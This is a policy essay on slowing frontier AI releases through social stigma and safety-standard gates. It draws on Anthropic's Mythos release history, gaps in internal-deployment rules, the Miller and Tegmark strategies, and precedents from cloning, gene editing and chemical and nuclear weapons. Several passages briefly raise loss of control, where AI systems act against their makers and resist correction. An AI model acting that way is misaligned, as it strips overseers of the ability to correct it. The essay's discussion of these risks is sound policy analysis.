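# Slowing frontier AI releases through social stigma and safety standards

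## What a frontier AI release is, and two ways to slow it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A handful of companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A release happens when one of them makes a model available outside the company, to selected customers or to everyone. Some people want frontier releases to come more slowly and have proposed two tools, which some would use together. One is stigma, which would make it disreputable to build the most advanced systems. The other is a safety-standard gate, a rule that forbids release until the developer has shown that the model meets a stated safety standard, as makers of drugs and aircraft must do for their products.

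### From training to general release

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the usual order of events. According to its *System Card* (2026), the model first learned from a mix of public internet text, private datasets and material generated by other models, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, Anthropic shaped it into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. Along the way, the company kept several versions, including a "helpful only" one without safeguards, which it used in some tests of dangerous abilities.

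The next step was internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without release. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own computer systems. For the first time, the company set aside 24 hours to review a model's alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend) before opening it to staff at large, who got the first early version on 24 February 2026.

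Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced a limited release. Its tests had shown that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company therefore offered it only to a small number of partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic chose this restriction, which its own safety policy did not require.

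A successor went on general release on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of one new model, with the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Anyone could use Fable 5, but filters detected requests about hacking or dangerous biology and passed them to an older, weaker model. Only vetted partners could use Mythos 5, which had those filters lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had held that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this class.

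So a release is not always a single event. The same weights can be public in one form and restricted in another on the same day. Anthropic still works this way, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page offers the unfiltered version only to vetted security teams and life scientists. A release can also be reversed, as when US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time in 2026. Anyone who writes a rule about releases has to decide which of these steps counts as one.

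### Why anyone wants delay, and what delay costs

Misuse is the most concrete worry. A model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. Others fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions and people can no longer correct them. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as wanting the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, so that institutions and alignment research can keep up. Job loss is another concern. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants policy to slow job losses to give society time to adapt. But slowing releases would also delay benefits. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* lists faster economic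 growth, new technologies and new cures. Some drawbacks are more immediate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that partners using Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks, and organisations outside the programme could not run the same search on their own code.

### Where each tool acts

Stigma is shared moral disapproval of people or organisations for what they do, which makes them lose status, partners or money. It has no fixed place in the sequence above. It could act before training starts, if engineers turn down jobs or investors withhold money, and again at release, if customers don't want to be associated with the product. It doesn't require a law, and no particular person or body decides when it applies.

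A safety-standard gate applies between internal deployment and release. The developer may already be using the model internally but cannot release it until the standard is met. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a 2025 debate, the physicist Max Tegmark called such a gate an "FDA for AI", after the US drug regulator. The company would have to persuade independent experts with no financial stake that the harms are small enough to accept. Amodei prefers the comparison with aviation. He would have outside testers examine the largest models and would let the government block those that pose unacceptable risks. Whether a gate also covers limited release depends on how legislators define "release".

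A boycott can look like stigma, but boycotters stop buying something to win a demand and come back once they have won it. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stayed off the city's buses for about a year from December 1955 and returned when segregated seating ended. Stigma doesn't require a demand or a purchase, so someone who has never paid for a chatbot can still think less of a person who builds one.

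A ban forbids something without offering a test that would make it legal. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, bans certain kinds of social scoring. A moratorium is a temporary halt, and it need not apply to models. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced, targets data centers. A gate, by contrast, lets any developer that meets the standard go ahead.

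Tegmark and his opponent, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, spent much of their debate on the difference between banning a system and requiring its developer to show first that it is safe. They began with the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Ball objected that a law against superintelligence would have to define it, and that any workable definition would also cover systems most people would want, such as one that had largely solved mathematics. Tegmark replied that safety standards make the definition unnecessary, because lawmakers need only specify the harms society will not accept and require the company to show that its product avoids them. This answers the objection about definitions fairly well but, as Ball argued next, leaves open how anyone could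 show that for a system with so many uses.

Three other measures leave the decision to release with the company:

- **A transparency rule** obliges a developer to publish its safety procedures, tests or incidents, without needing permission to release. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, works this way. Anthropic supported it, but Amodei now argues that disclosure is too weak and that AI needs binding rules.
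- **Liability after harm** lets victims sue once the damage is done. Ball generally favours it, but he conceded its limit with an example. If someone used an OpenAI model to start a pandemic that cost a hundred trillion dollars, the lawsuits would bankrupt OpenAI and still leave most of the damage unpaid.
- **Voluntary testing** gives outsiders a look at the model but no veto. Anthropic let outside groups, some of them government bodies, test Mythos Preview for cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks, and took their results into account in its own assessment.

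### The internal deployment gap

A rule on release applies only when a developer tries to release a model. Before that, the company can train the model, give its staff access and use it in its own work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on this stage, expects developers to use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else has them, and found that governance of such use appeared to be absent.

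Laws written since then have covered some of the ground. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared four frameworks, and the differences turn largely on what it means to "deploy" a model:

| Framework | What triggers the main duties | What it asks about internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Making a frontier model available to a third party | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; a review before a company uses a model "extensively" inside, a word neither law defines |
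| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a 2025 bill) | Providing access outside the developer's custody | Code, data and weights on request, but the ban on non-compliant deployment cannot reach a model that never leaves |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Placing on the market, or putting into service, including for "own use" | Probably covered, though untested; the detailed model reports fall due only when a model goes on the market |

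Of the four, only the federal bill contains anything like a gate in the sense used here, and that gate applies only to release outside the company. Kwon and Casper also note that internal versions often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the versions customers get, such as access to the company's own code and the ability to start training runs.

This matters because developers use their models before releasing them. In March 2026, before any partner had been announced for Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about working with the model. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, but the model was already helping Anthropic's staff at a stage that a release gate would not have affected.

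Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year, and worked alongside people on more than 90% of it. No part of the measured work ran fully autonomously, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic produced these figures itself. The closest thing to an outside check is an 11-week assessment by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The speed-up estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks,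 and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative.

If a regulator delays a model's release for six months, the developer can still use the model during that time to build the next one. AI progress then seems slower to the public but may not be slower inside the company, and the gap between what the company has and what the public knows about grows. Losing six months of sales might still slow the developer, and which effect is larger probably varies from company to company.

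Legislators could extend the safety standard to cover internal use as well as release. Anthropic's 24-hour review was a small version of this, though the company both set the test and judged the result, and it later reported finding problems in its own safety processes after using the model internally. A legal version would be hard to draft because, as Kwon and Casper note, a model can move gradually from experiment to daily reliance without any one moment that counts as deployment. Stigma doesn't depend on defining deployment, since it attaches to people rather than to a product launch. But people can only disapprove of what they know about, and internal use generates no user reports or press coverage.

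### Three aims that people run together

Calls to "slow down AI" can mean at least three things. The Institute for Progress similarly finds the word "pacing" vague enough to cover many possible policies. The differences matter because a measure can achieve one aim and do nothing for another.

The most modest aim is to delay a particular release, usually so that the developer can build safeguards or outsiders can prepare. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. The general public waited nine weeks for a model of that class, which gave software maintainers time to fix flaws. The delay did not visibly slow anything else, and by the end of it Anthropic had a new model, which it described as the most capable it had ever trained.

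Slowing the whole frontier is a much larger undertaking. It means lengthening the time between one best-in-the-world model and the next, regardless of who builds them or whether the developer sells them. This is the aim behind Anthropic's remark about an option to pause. A release gate helps only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for the next model or by occupying researchers with safety work, and the internal deployment gap works against this aim.

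Another goal is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This goal concerns where development should stop, at least for now, more than how fast it should go. Someone who holds it could accept a new chatbot every month as long as none came close to superintelligence, while someone who only wants slower frontier development might accept superintelligence arriving in 2060. Ball expects that by about 2030 some systems will be better than any person at law and coding without posing the dangers Tegmark fears, so in Ball's view even a carefully defined limit risks stopping the wrong systems.

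A gate could serve any of the three, depending on how high the standard is. Under Tegmark's version, a company may not release a very powerful system until it can show that it can keep the system under control. If that takes a month, the gate delays one release by a month. If nobody can do it for decades, the gate amounts to a ban on releasing superintelligence, though not on building it.

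## How stigma is supposed to slow AI development

People who want to use stigma against frontier AI have two ideas of how it would work. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, expects disapproval to slow the companies directly, because engineers, investors and suppliers would stop helping them and they would run short of what they need. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, expects company leaders to keep racing whatever people think of them. He thinks disapproval matters because it could push the US government to stop the race.

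### Miller's chokepoints

Miller set out the idea in a 2023 essay for a contest on the likelihood of developers building human-level general AI by 2043. He thought most forecasters concentrated on the technical problem and assumed that money and talent would keep flowing, when a moral backlash could cut off both. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to set off the backlash among people who had already learned to fear the technology from decades of science fiction. The essay only predicted a backlash, but Miller called for one in later forum comments.

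Miller listed four chokepoints, resources that a frontier company needs and that other people could withhold. One of them is talent. He argues that AI researchers take their high status for granted and would lose it if the public came to see their work as evil. Dates would turn them down, relatives would stop calling and landlords would refuse them. Many would leave, since they could earn good money in cybersecurity, gaming or other software. Miller also thinks they would cope badly with disapproval because they have had no practice, unlike researchers in fields such as behaviour genetics, who have lived with it for decades. Fewer and less able people would then do the research.

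Anecdotal evidence for his prediction that AI researchers would become "undateable" is mixed. 果壳's *美国年轻人恋爱新观* (2026), a Chinese article on American dating, describes a matchmaking show in San Francisco where the audience booed when the host announced that two of the four bachelors worked in AI. The host had run the show in seven cities and had not seen so strong a reaction in any other. But 字母榜's *丈母娘也开始抢AI人了* (2026) reports the opposite from 2RedBeans, a matchmaking service for Chinese people abroad. Its founder, Zhao Qinghua, says clients rank OpenAI and Anthropic staff in the top tier, partly because of the fortunes they may make from their shares. The two groups of daters are very different, but the anecdotes suggest that a job can lose status in one social circle while gaining it in another, and that engineers have some choice of which circle they join.

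Stigma would also cut off funding. Many investors already avoid weapons, tobacco and gambling, and funds that screen companies on ethical grounds could add AI to the list. Miller then relies on contagion, the feeling that anything close to a tainted thing is tainted too. A large listed company that owned or backed a frontier lab would share its bad reputation. Some investors would sell their shares, the falling price would lead others to sell, and eventually the parent company would have to close or divest the lab.

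The falling share price is the weak step in this argument. Once disapproving investors have sold, other investors can buy the shares cheaply and profit if the business still makes money. Miller grants that some contrarians would buy, but answers that they could lose heavily if the stigma lasted. That seems right only if stigma also cuts the company's earnings, so the funding chokepoint would work only alongside pressure from customers or at another chokepoint. A reader of the essay made the related point that the rewards from better AI are far larger and easier to collect than those from technologies such as human cloning. Miller replied that the benefits of general AI are speculative, and that the public would stop believing in them if it came to disapprove of the technology.

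Stigma would also spread to AI companies' suppliers, including firms that provide chips, cloud computing, legal advice and banking, and even caterers and security guards. Suppliers worried about their own reputations would drop AI companies as customers. But the suppliers most likely to do this seem to be the ones that are easiest to replace. A caterer with plenty of other customers could stop serving a lab, but the lab could easily hire another. A maker of advanced AI chips is much harder to replace, but it also has much more to lose by refusing to sell.

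Law is the last chokepoint, and stigma could help both to pass laws and to enforce them. Legislators find it easier to ban something that people already consider shameful, as Miller thinks happened with chemical weapons and human cloning. Stigma also helps enforcement, because friends and colleagues report violations and police believe in the rule they are enforcing. Prosecutors could also try using existing laws, such as those against reckless endangerment. Miller thinks global regulation of AI is probably impossible without global stigma.

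### Tegmark's trapped leaders

Tegmark's version begins with the case Miller's handles least well, that of companies with plenty of money and strong reasons to continue. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking developers to pause work on more powerful models. According to O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, none of the major companies did so, and Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company. When the institute released a new statement on 22 October 2025, Tegmark wrote to the heads of all the major US developers but didn't expect them to sign. He told O'Brien that he felt for them because each was under pressure not to let a rival get ahead, which was why he wanted to stigmatise the race "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in".

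Slowing AI development is a collective action problem. Suppose each of three labs would like all three to stop, but would rather keep going than stop alone. Shaming one lab achieves little, since it would fall behind the others if it gave in. A law that binds all three removes each lab's reason to keep going. On this view, stigma has to reach enough voters that politicians feel safer passing such a law than waiting, but it doesn't have to hurt anyone's pay or love life.

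Competition may not really trap the leaders. In September 2026, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders had described AI as speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase. Trapped leaders might well talk like that. But the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that much of the labs' recklessness comes from belief, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. This matters for Tegmark's plan because trapped leaders should welcome a law that stops everyone at once, while leaders who believe they must win would fight it and might not care what outsiders thought of them.

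Officials also have to agree that there is a danger to prevent. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when a former Anthropic researcher warned of extinction that same month, other AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. Public pressure would have to overcome this kind of resistance within the government.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

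Tegmark tried to put the strategy into practice in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Its stated aim is to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In game theory, common knowledge is something that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. It matters because people who privately dislike the race may keep quiet if they think they are alone.

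The organisers therefore looked for signatories who agree on little else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired head of the US armed forces Mike Mullen, an AI adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories soon after the launch and described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later counted 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

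The statement came with a poll of 2,000 US adults. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who said never and 34% who would accept it once shown to be safe. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Some 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

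Tegmark has used that last figure to claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but this counts everyone who chose another answer as an opponent of racing. The 64% is a better guide, though it comes from an organisation with a stake in the result.

In Shapira's debate, Tegmark's second answer to Ball's objection about definitions was that the statement's vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". He compared the statement to laws against child pornography. People agreed that they wanted some kind of ban before anyone had settled the age limit or defined pornography, he said, and this agreement created the political will for experts to work out the details.

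The comparison fits the order of events better than it fits what people agreed on. Opponents of child pornography mostly object to the same thing, but by Tegmark's own account the signatories had different objections. Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security, Bannon and others feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders were defending human dignity. Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher, signed but denied that the statement was a ban in the usual sense, describing it as a request for adequate safety measures. A developer might one day satisfy Russell or Mullen with evidence that a system stays under control, but that evidence would not satisfy someone who objects to machines making workers obsolete. These allies may therefore disagree as soon as a government asks them when the prohibition should end.

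### Whom to stigmatise

Miller wants to stigmatise people, whereas Tegmark talks about stigmatising the AI race. In the forum comments, Miller argued that people naturally direct moral judgement at other people, and that those who warn of extinction but won't condemn anyone for risking it will seem insincere. He would condemn the leaders, staff, investors, lobbyists and online defenders of companies that are trying to build superintelligence. He would later welcome back anyone who quit and blew the whistle.

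Several people who shared Miller's fears still objected. One would condemn the work or the company's goal but be much slower to condemn individuals, because calling people evil makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. Miller replied that a decade of polite conversation had not slowed the companies. Another critic would have targeted only the chief executives. If a small movement calls someone evil, onlookers have to pick a side, and they may well decide that the movement is the unpleasant one. Miller answered that most people already worry about AI and only need to learn that they are the majority, which is Tegmark's point about common knowledge. But the polls measure worry about AI, and someone who worries about it can still be friendly to a neighbour who works on it.

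Some of the people Miller would stigmatise also replied. An alignment researcher at OpenAI found the discussion's comparisons with Nazi Germany abhorrent and said they removed any wish to talk to the people making them. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable put the chance that this work was a horrible mistake at about 25%, but kept doing it because they believed it reduced the danger on balance. This person suggested condemning particular acts, such as broken promises, rather than people's choice of employer. The Anthropic employee had clearly considered the moral argument already, so stigma could add only social pressure.

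People can also condemn the goal of building superintelligence without believing that anyone will reach it. Newport thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build it and dismisses the idea that their models will work out how. He blames the pursuit of superintelligence for reckless experiments and wants the rest of AI development to continue. A stigma on the goal can therefore attract people who disagree about the risk of extinction. However, a company can easily avoid the stigma by training the same models without talking about superintelligence.

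In another exchange, a critic distinguished people responsible for building superintelligence from people merely associated with it, and Miller largely agreed that only the first group deserves stigma. So Miller, the critic and Newport would not stigmatize a self-driving car engineer. The San Francisco audience might, since it booed as soon as it heard that the men worked in AI.

It is harder to decide whether stigma should apply to safety researchers at frontier labs. Miller regards much of their work as public relations for the company, while others see it as the best reason for a careful person to work there. Asking who is responsible doesn't settle the question, because a method that makes a model behave as intended can also make it easier to sell. If the public exempts safety staff from stigma, their presence may also protect the company. One teacher quoted by 果壳 thinks less of dates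 who work at OpenAI but trusts Anthropic more because it speaks publicly about safety. That could mean stigma is favoring the more careful company or that Anthropic's publicity is effective.

Miller's essay proposes that stigma should spread from AI developers to the companies that supply their chips. Under the narrower test, a supplier that knows what its biggest customers are building seems to bear some responsibility, but the same chips can also train a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A supplier could respond by choosing its customers, but outsiders would struggle to check whether it had. Similarly, they can usually see who employs an engineer but not what the engineer works on. Stigma will therefore tend to depend on what outsiders can see, however carefully its supporters draw the line.

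### Pay against status

A lab can try to make up for a bad reputation by offering its staff more money. 字母榜 reports that current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, and that about 75 of them made around $30 million each. Miller accepts that critics can't take such sums away, but hopes they can at least make the work less prestigious.

Suppose a lab needs 200 new engineers and 1,000 people are good enough. At a salary of $500,000, 20% of them would accept, which is exactly enough. Each extra $25,000 wins over another 2% of those willing to consider the job. Now suppose that a share *s* of the 1,000 refuses to apply at any salary. The lab has to get its 200 from the 1,000 × (1 − *s*) who remain, so the share of them who accept must rise from 0.2 to 0.2 ÷ (1 − *s*). The raise it has to offer is

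$250,000 × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*).

| Share who refuse to apply | Share of the rest who must accept | Raise needed | New salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | about $28,000 | about $528,000 |
| 20% | 25% | $62,500 | $562,500 |
| 50% | 40% | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| 80% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |

At refusal rates above 80%, no salary is enough, because fewer than 200 candidates remain. If the lab must also give 2,000 existing staff the raise, a 20% refusal rate costs it about $138 million a year and a 50% rate costs $550 million. A company that spends $20 billion a year on computing could afford either amount. These figures depend on how strongly people respond to money. If each extra $25,000 won over only 1%, every raise in the table would double.

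Outright refusal also has much more effect than reluctance. If half the candidates would still take the job but wanted an extra $100,000 for the embarrassment, the lab would need a raise of only $50,000, a fifth of what it would need if that half refused outright. A rich lab can therefore offset mild stigma with higher pay. Stigma would hurt the lab more if the people who refused had rare skills, because money can't quickly produce more people with those skills.

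### Who leaves, and what else could go wrong

The people who refuse are unlikely to be a random sample. *A brief observation on AGI risk and employee selection (from my email)*, a reader's email published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in March 2023, warns that stigma would discourage prosocial and thoughtful people and raise the odds of a bad outcome. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose that half of the 1,000 engineers are careful, and that 60% of the careful ones refuse to apply but only 20% of the others do. The lab can still fill its 200 places by paying about $167,000 more. If careful and careless applicants respond equally to the money, a third of the new hires will be careful instead of half, so the lab will work as fast as before but with less care.

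Miller replies that well-meaning people have worked inside these companies for years without slowing them down, so little is lost if they leave. A resignation can also help by drawing attention to a warning, as one Anthropic researcher's did. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the researcher's view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Their support carried weight because they still worked there, and a campaign that drove out all such insiders would lose that support. The objection seems strongest for the few people who can influence whether a company holds a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview when no rule required it. It matters less for the many more who do routine engineering.

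Much of the anger at AI companies has little to do with superintelligence. *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Altman as public enemy number one in the backlash against data centres. A company might calm that anger by paying for its own power supply and still train the same model. In Shapira's debate, Ball raised a similar worry about jobs, that a panel of union representatives and other interested parties might block a useful model that had no chance of taking over the world. Tegmark agreed that this was a real danger.

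Miller's theory depends on anger of this kind, since all the triggers in his essay are harms from ordinary AI. He expects the anger to spread, so that people who loathe AI for any reason withhold their work, money and votes from the whole industry. That could slow frontier companies, which need data centres, but it would also affect the self-driving car engineer whom Miller wants to spare.

Hostility could also turn into threats or violence. Miller's essay rules out violence on the practical ground that activists who use it lose their moral advantage. This gives organisers a reason for restraint, but an angry stranger may not care about the movement's reputation. One forum critic was willing to say that the companies were probably committing an atrocity, but hesitated to call individuals evil for fear of dehumanising them. That caution seems wise, because a campaign that tells parents that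 particular people are about to kill their children will have trouble explaining why they should stop at shunning them. Condemning the company or its goal lowers the risk, but may be less effective if Miller is right that people mostly judge other people.

Official approval could completely remove the stigma. Once a regulator had passed a model, the company could advertise the approval, and its engineers could tell people they met socially that the government had checked the product. Tegmark would count this as success if the standard was good. The Statement includes conditions for lifting the prohibition, and he hopes that companies will compete to meet safety standards and come to value the staff who help them do it. Approval looks worse to someone who wants to slow the whole frontier, because sales of the approved model help pay for the next one. A regulator could limit this effect by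 approving only a particular version for a stated use, without endorsing the company's wider aims, but most customers would probably remember only that the model had passed.

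## Technologies that stigma has restrained, and those it has not

Miller and Tegmark both rely on shame to hold back a technology that people could build and would profit from. Past technologies are an imperfect test of this, because people usually had other reasons to hold back, such as poor performance, high cost, or the risk of retaliation. Only restraint that these reasons can't explain is evidence that stigma worked.

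### Cloned and edited babies

Human reproductive cloning looks like the clearest case of stigma restraining a technology. To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell of the animal they want to copy, then implant the resulting embryo in a surrogate. They first cloned a mammal this way in 1996, producing Dolly the sheep. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes the main moral objection, that a clone would grow up without a unique identity and under pressure to repeat someone else's life. 63 science academies also asked for a worldwide ban, according to *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* (Lorenzi), but wanted to keep therapeutic cloning, in which scientists take stem cells from a cloned embryo and never implant it.

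Many countries banned human reproductive cloning, but states could not agree on a global ban. Some refused to ban reproductive cloning alone because that would imply approval of therapeutic cloning, while others wanted to allow therapeutic cloning and refused to ban both. After four years of argument, the UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Even so, nobody has presented credible evidence of a cloned child in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep was born.

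Safety explains much of this. Langlois notes that even supporters of cloning mostly agree that trying it on people now would be unethical, because cloning fails so often in animals and could harm mother and child. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (2019) reports 16 pregnancies from 325 cloned embryos transferred to 65 surrogate monkeys. Even without stigma, a doctor would struggle to find women willing to go through that. There was also little money in human cloning, since most infertile couples have other options. Because few people had a strong incentive to clone humans, it is hard to say how much stigma added.

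Scientists have continued to clone monkeys. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (2024) describes a rhesus monkey born after researchers replaced the part of the cloned embryo that forms the placenta. If such methods improve enough to answer the safety objection to human cloning, only the moral objection will remain. There may already be commercial interest in human cloning. According to Futurism's *Meat Space*, an MIT Technology Review investigation found that the founders of a startup called R3 Bio hoped to grow brainless human clones as replacement bodies. Silicon Canals reports that the company categorically denies this. The denial might mean that people in this business still fear stigma, or that the story is wrong.

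Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA so that later generations inherit the change, is a better test because it is technically easier. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, to protect the children from their father's HIV. *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* reports that three children were born. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, He Jiankui was widely condemned in China and abroad, and leading scientists, including the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier, called for a moratorium. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him and two others of practising medicine without a licence. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* reports that China then tightened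 its law with a new civil code in 2020 and a criminal law amendment that took effect in March 2021.

Stigma did not prevent He Jiankui's experiment, although disapproval was already widespread. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* cites a survey of 39 countries in which 25 banned human genome editing by law and four, including China, relied on weaker guidelines. He Jiankui went ahead in secret. The reaction may have deterred others, since nobody has publicly reported another such birth, but the threat of prison could also explain this. Most parents who carry a disease gene can also have their embryos screened and implant a healthy one, so few need editing.

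Research on editing human embryos never stopped. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports new editing of single-cell human embryos. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) profiles Origin Genomics, a New York company that wants to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Its founder discussed the subject with a public radio reporter under her own name, less than eight years after He's announcement. Much of the disapproval was conditional from the start. The organisers of the 2018 summit on genome editing judged the risks too great for clinical trials, but also thought it was time to define a responsible path towards them.

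### Weapons that armies keep but don't use

Chemical weapons have been stigmatized for longer. The political scientists Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, trace the stigma to a conference at The Hague in 1899, where governments banned shells filled with asphyxiating gas before anyone had made one. Delegates agreed largely because they didn't think the ban mattered. Armies broke it in the First World War. Afterwards the chemical industry and the military's gas warfare departments wildly exaggerated the danger of new gases to win tariffs and budgets. This frightened the public into demanding another ban, which led to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The protocol prohibited use but let states keep preparing for chemical warfare. The later Chemical Weapons Convention also bans possession.

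The main armies of the Second World War mostly did not use their gas. Historians usually cite fear of retaliation, and the fact that few armies had prepared for gas warfare. Price and Tannenwald point to the Pacific war, in which the United States did not gas Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, even though gas would have worked well and Japan could not have replied in kind. They also argue that armies were unprepared partly because moral and legal opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. Military establishments rated gas favourably on many occasions, which counts against a third explanation, that it is not much use. The Pacific case is good evidence that stigma helped restrain the use of gas, though Price and Tannenwald don't rule out a role for deterrence.

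The taboo protected some people better than others. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, Japan used gas in China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. Italy defended itself by claiming that Ethiopia did not deserve to rank as a civilised nation, while Iraq admitted nothing until the last year of the war. Price (2013) argued that a large chemical attack in Syria had strengthened the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and the outcry was so widespread. But E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* points out that the threatened American, French and British strikes never came and that prosecutions looked unlikely. The denials show that governments still considered gas shameful, but this did not protect the people it killed. A stigmatised frontier lab might likewise continue its work but talk about it less.

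Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) quotes American leaders of the 1950s who expected small nuclear weapons to become ordinary ones, including Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who thought this ultimately inevitable. Tannenwald credits the shift away from that view to a grassroots movement, the UN and countries without the bomb, which pushed for a taboo on first use while the US government resisted. They won a patchwork of arms control treaties, nuclear-free zones and promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them. A 2017 treaty prohibits the weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

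Deterrence is the obvious rival to the taboo as an explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons, and after the 1950s the two are hard to separate. But deterrence poorly explains the first ten years, when the United States had a near monopoly and still did not use the bomb in Korea or to rescue the French at Dien Bien Phu. It also doesn't explain why American officials effectively ruled out nuclear weapons against Iraq in 1991. Price and Tannenwald concede that leaders also worried about shortages of bombs, doubtful military results and the opinion of allies. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, adds luck. With so few real decisions to study, nobody can measure how much stigma contributed, but it seems to have contributed something.

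The taboo on using nuclear weapons didn't stop countries from building them. The world's stockpile grew to roughly 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, and the five declared nuclear states may keep theirs under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants to slow the whole AI frontier, because a comparable taboo on AI would cover some uses of a model but not its training. A company can also use an unreleased model every day to build the next one, whereas a warhead does nothing until someone launches it.

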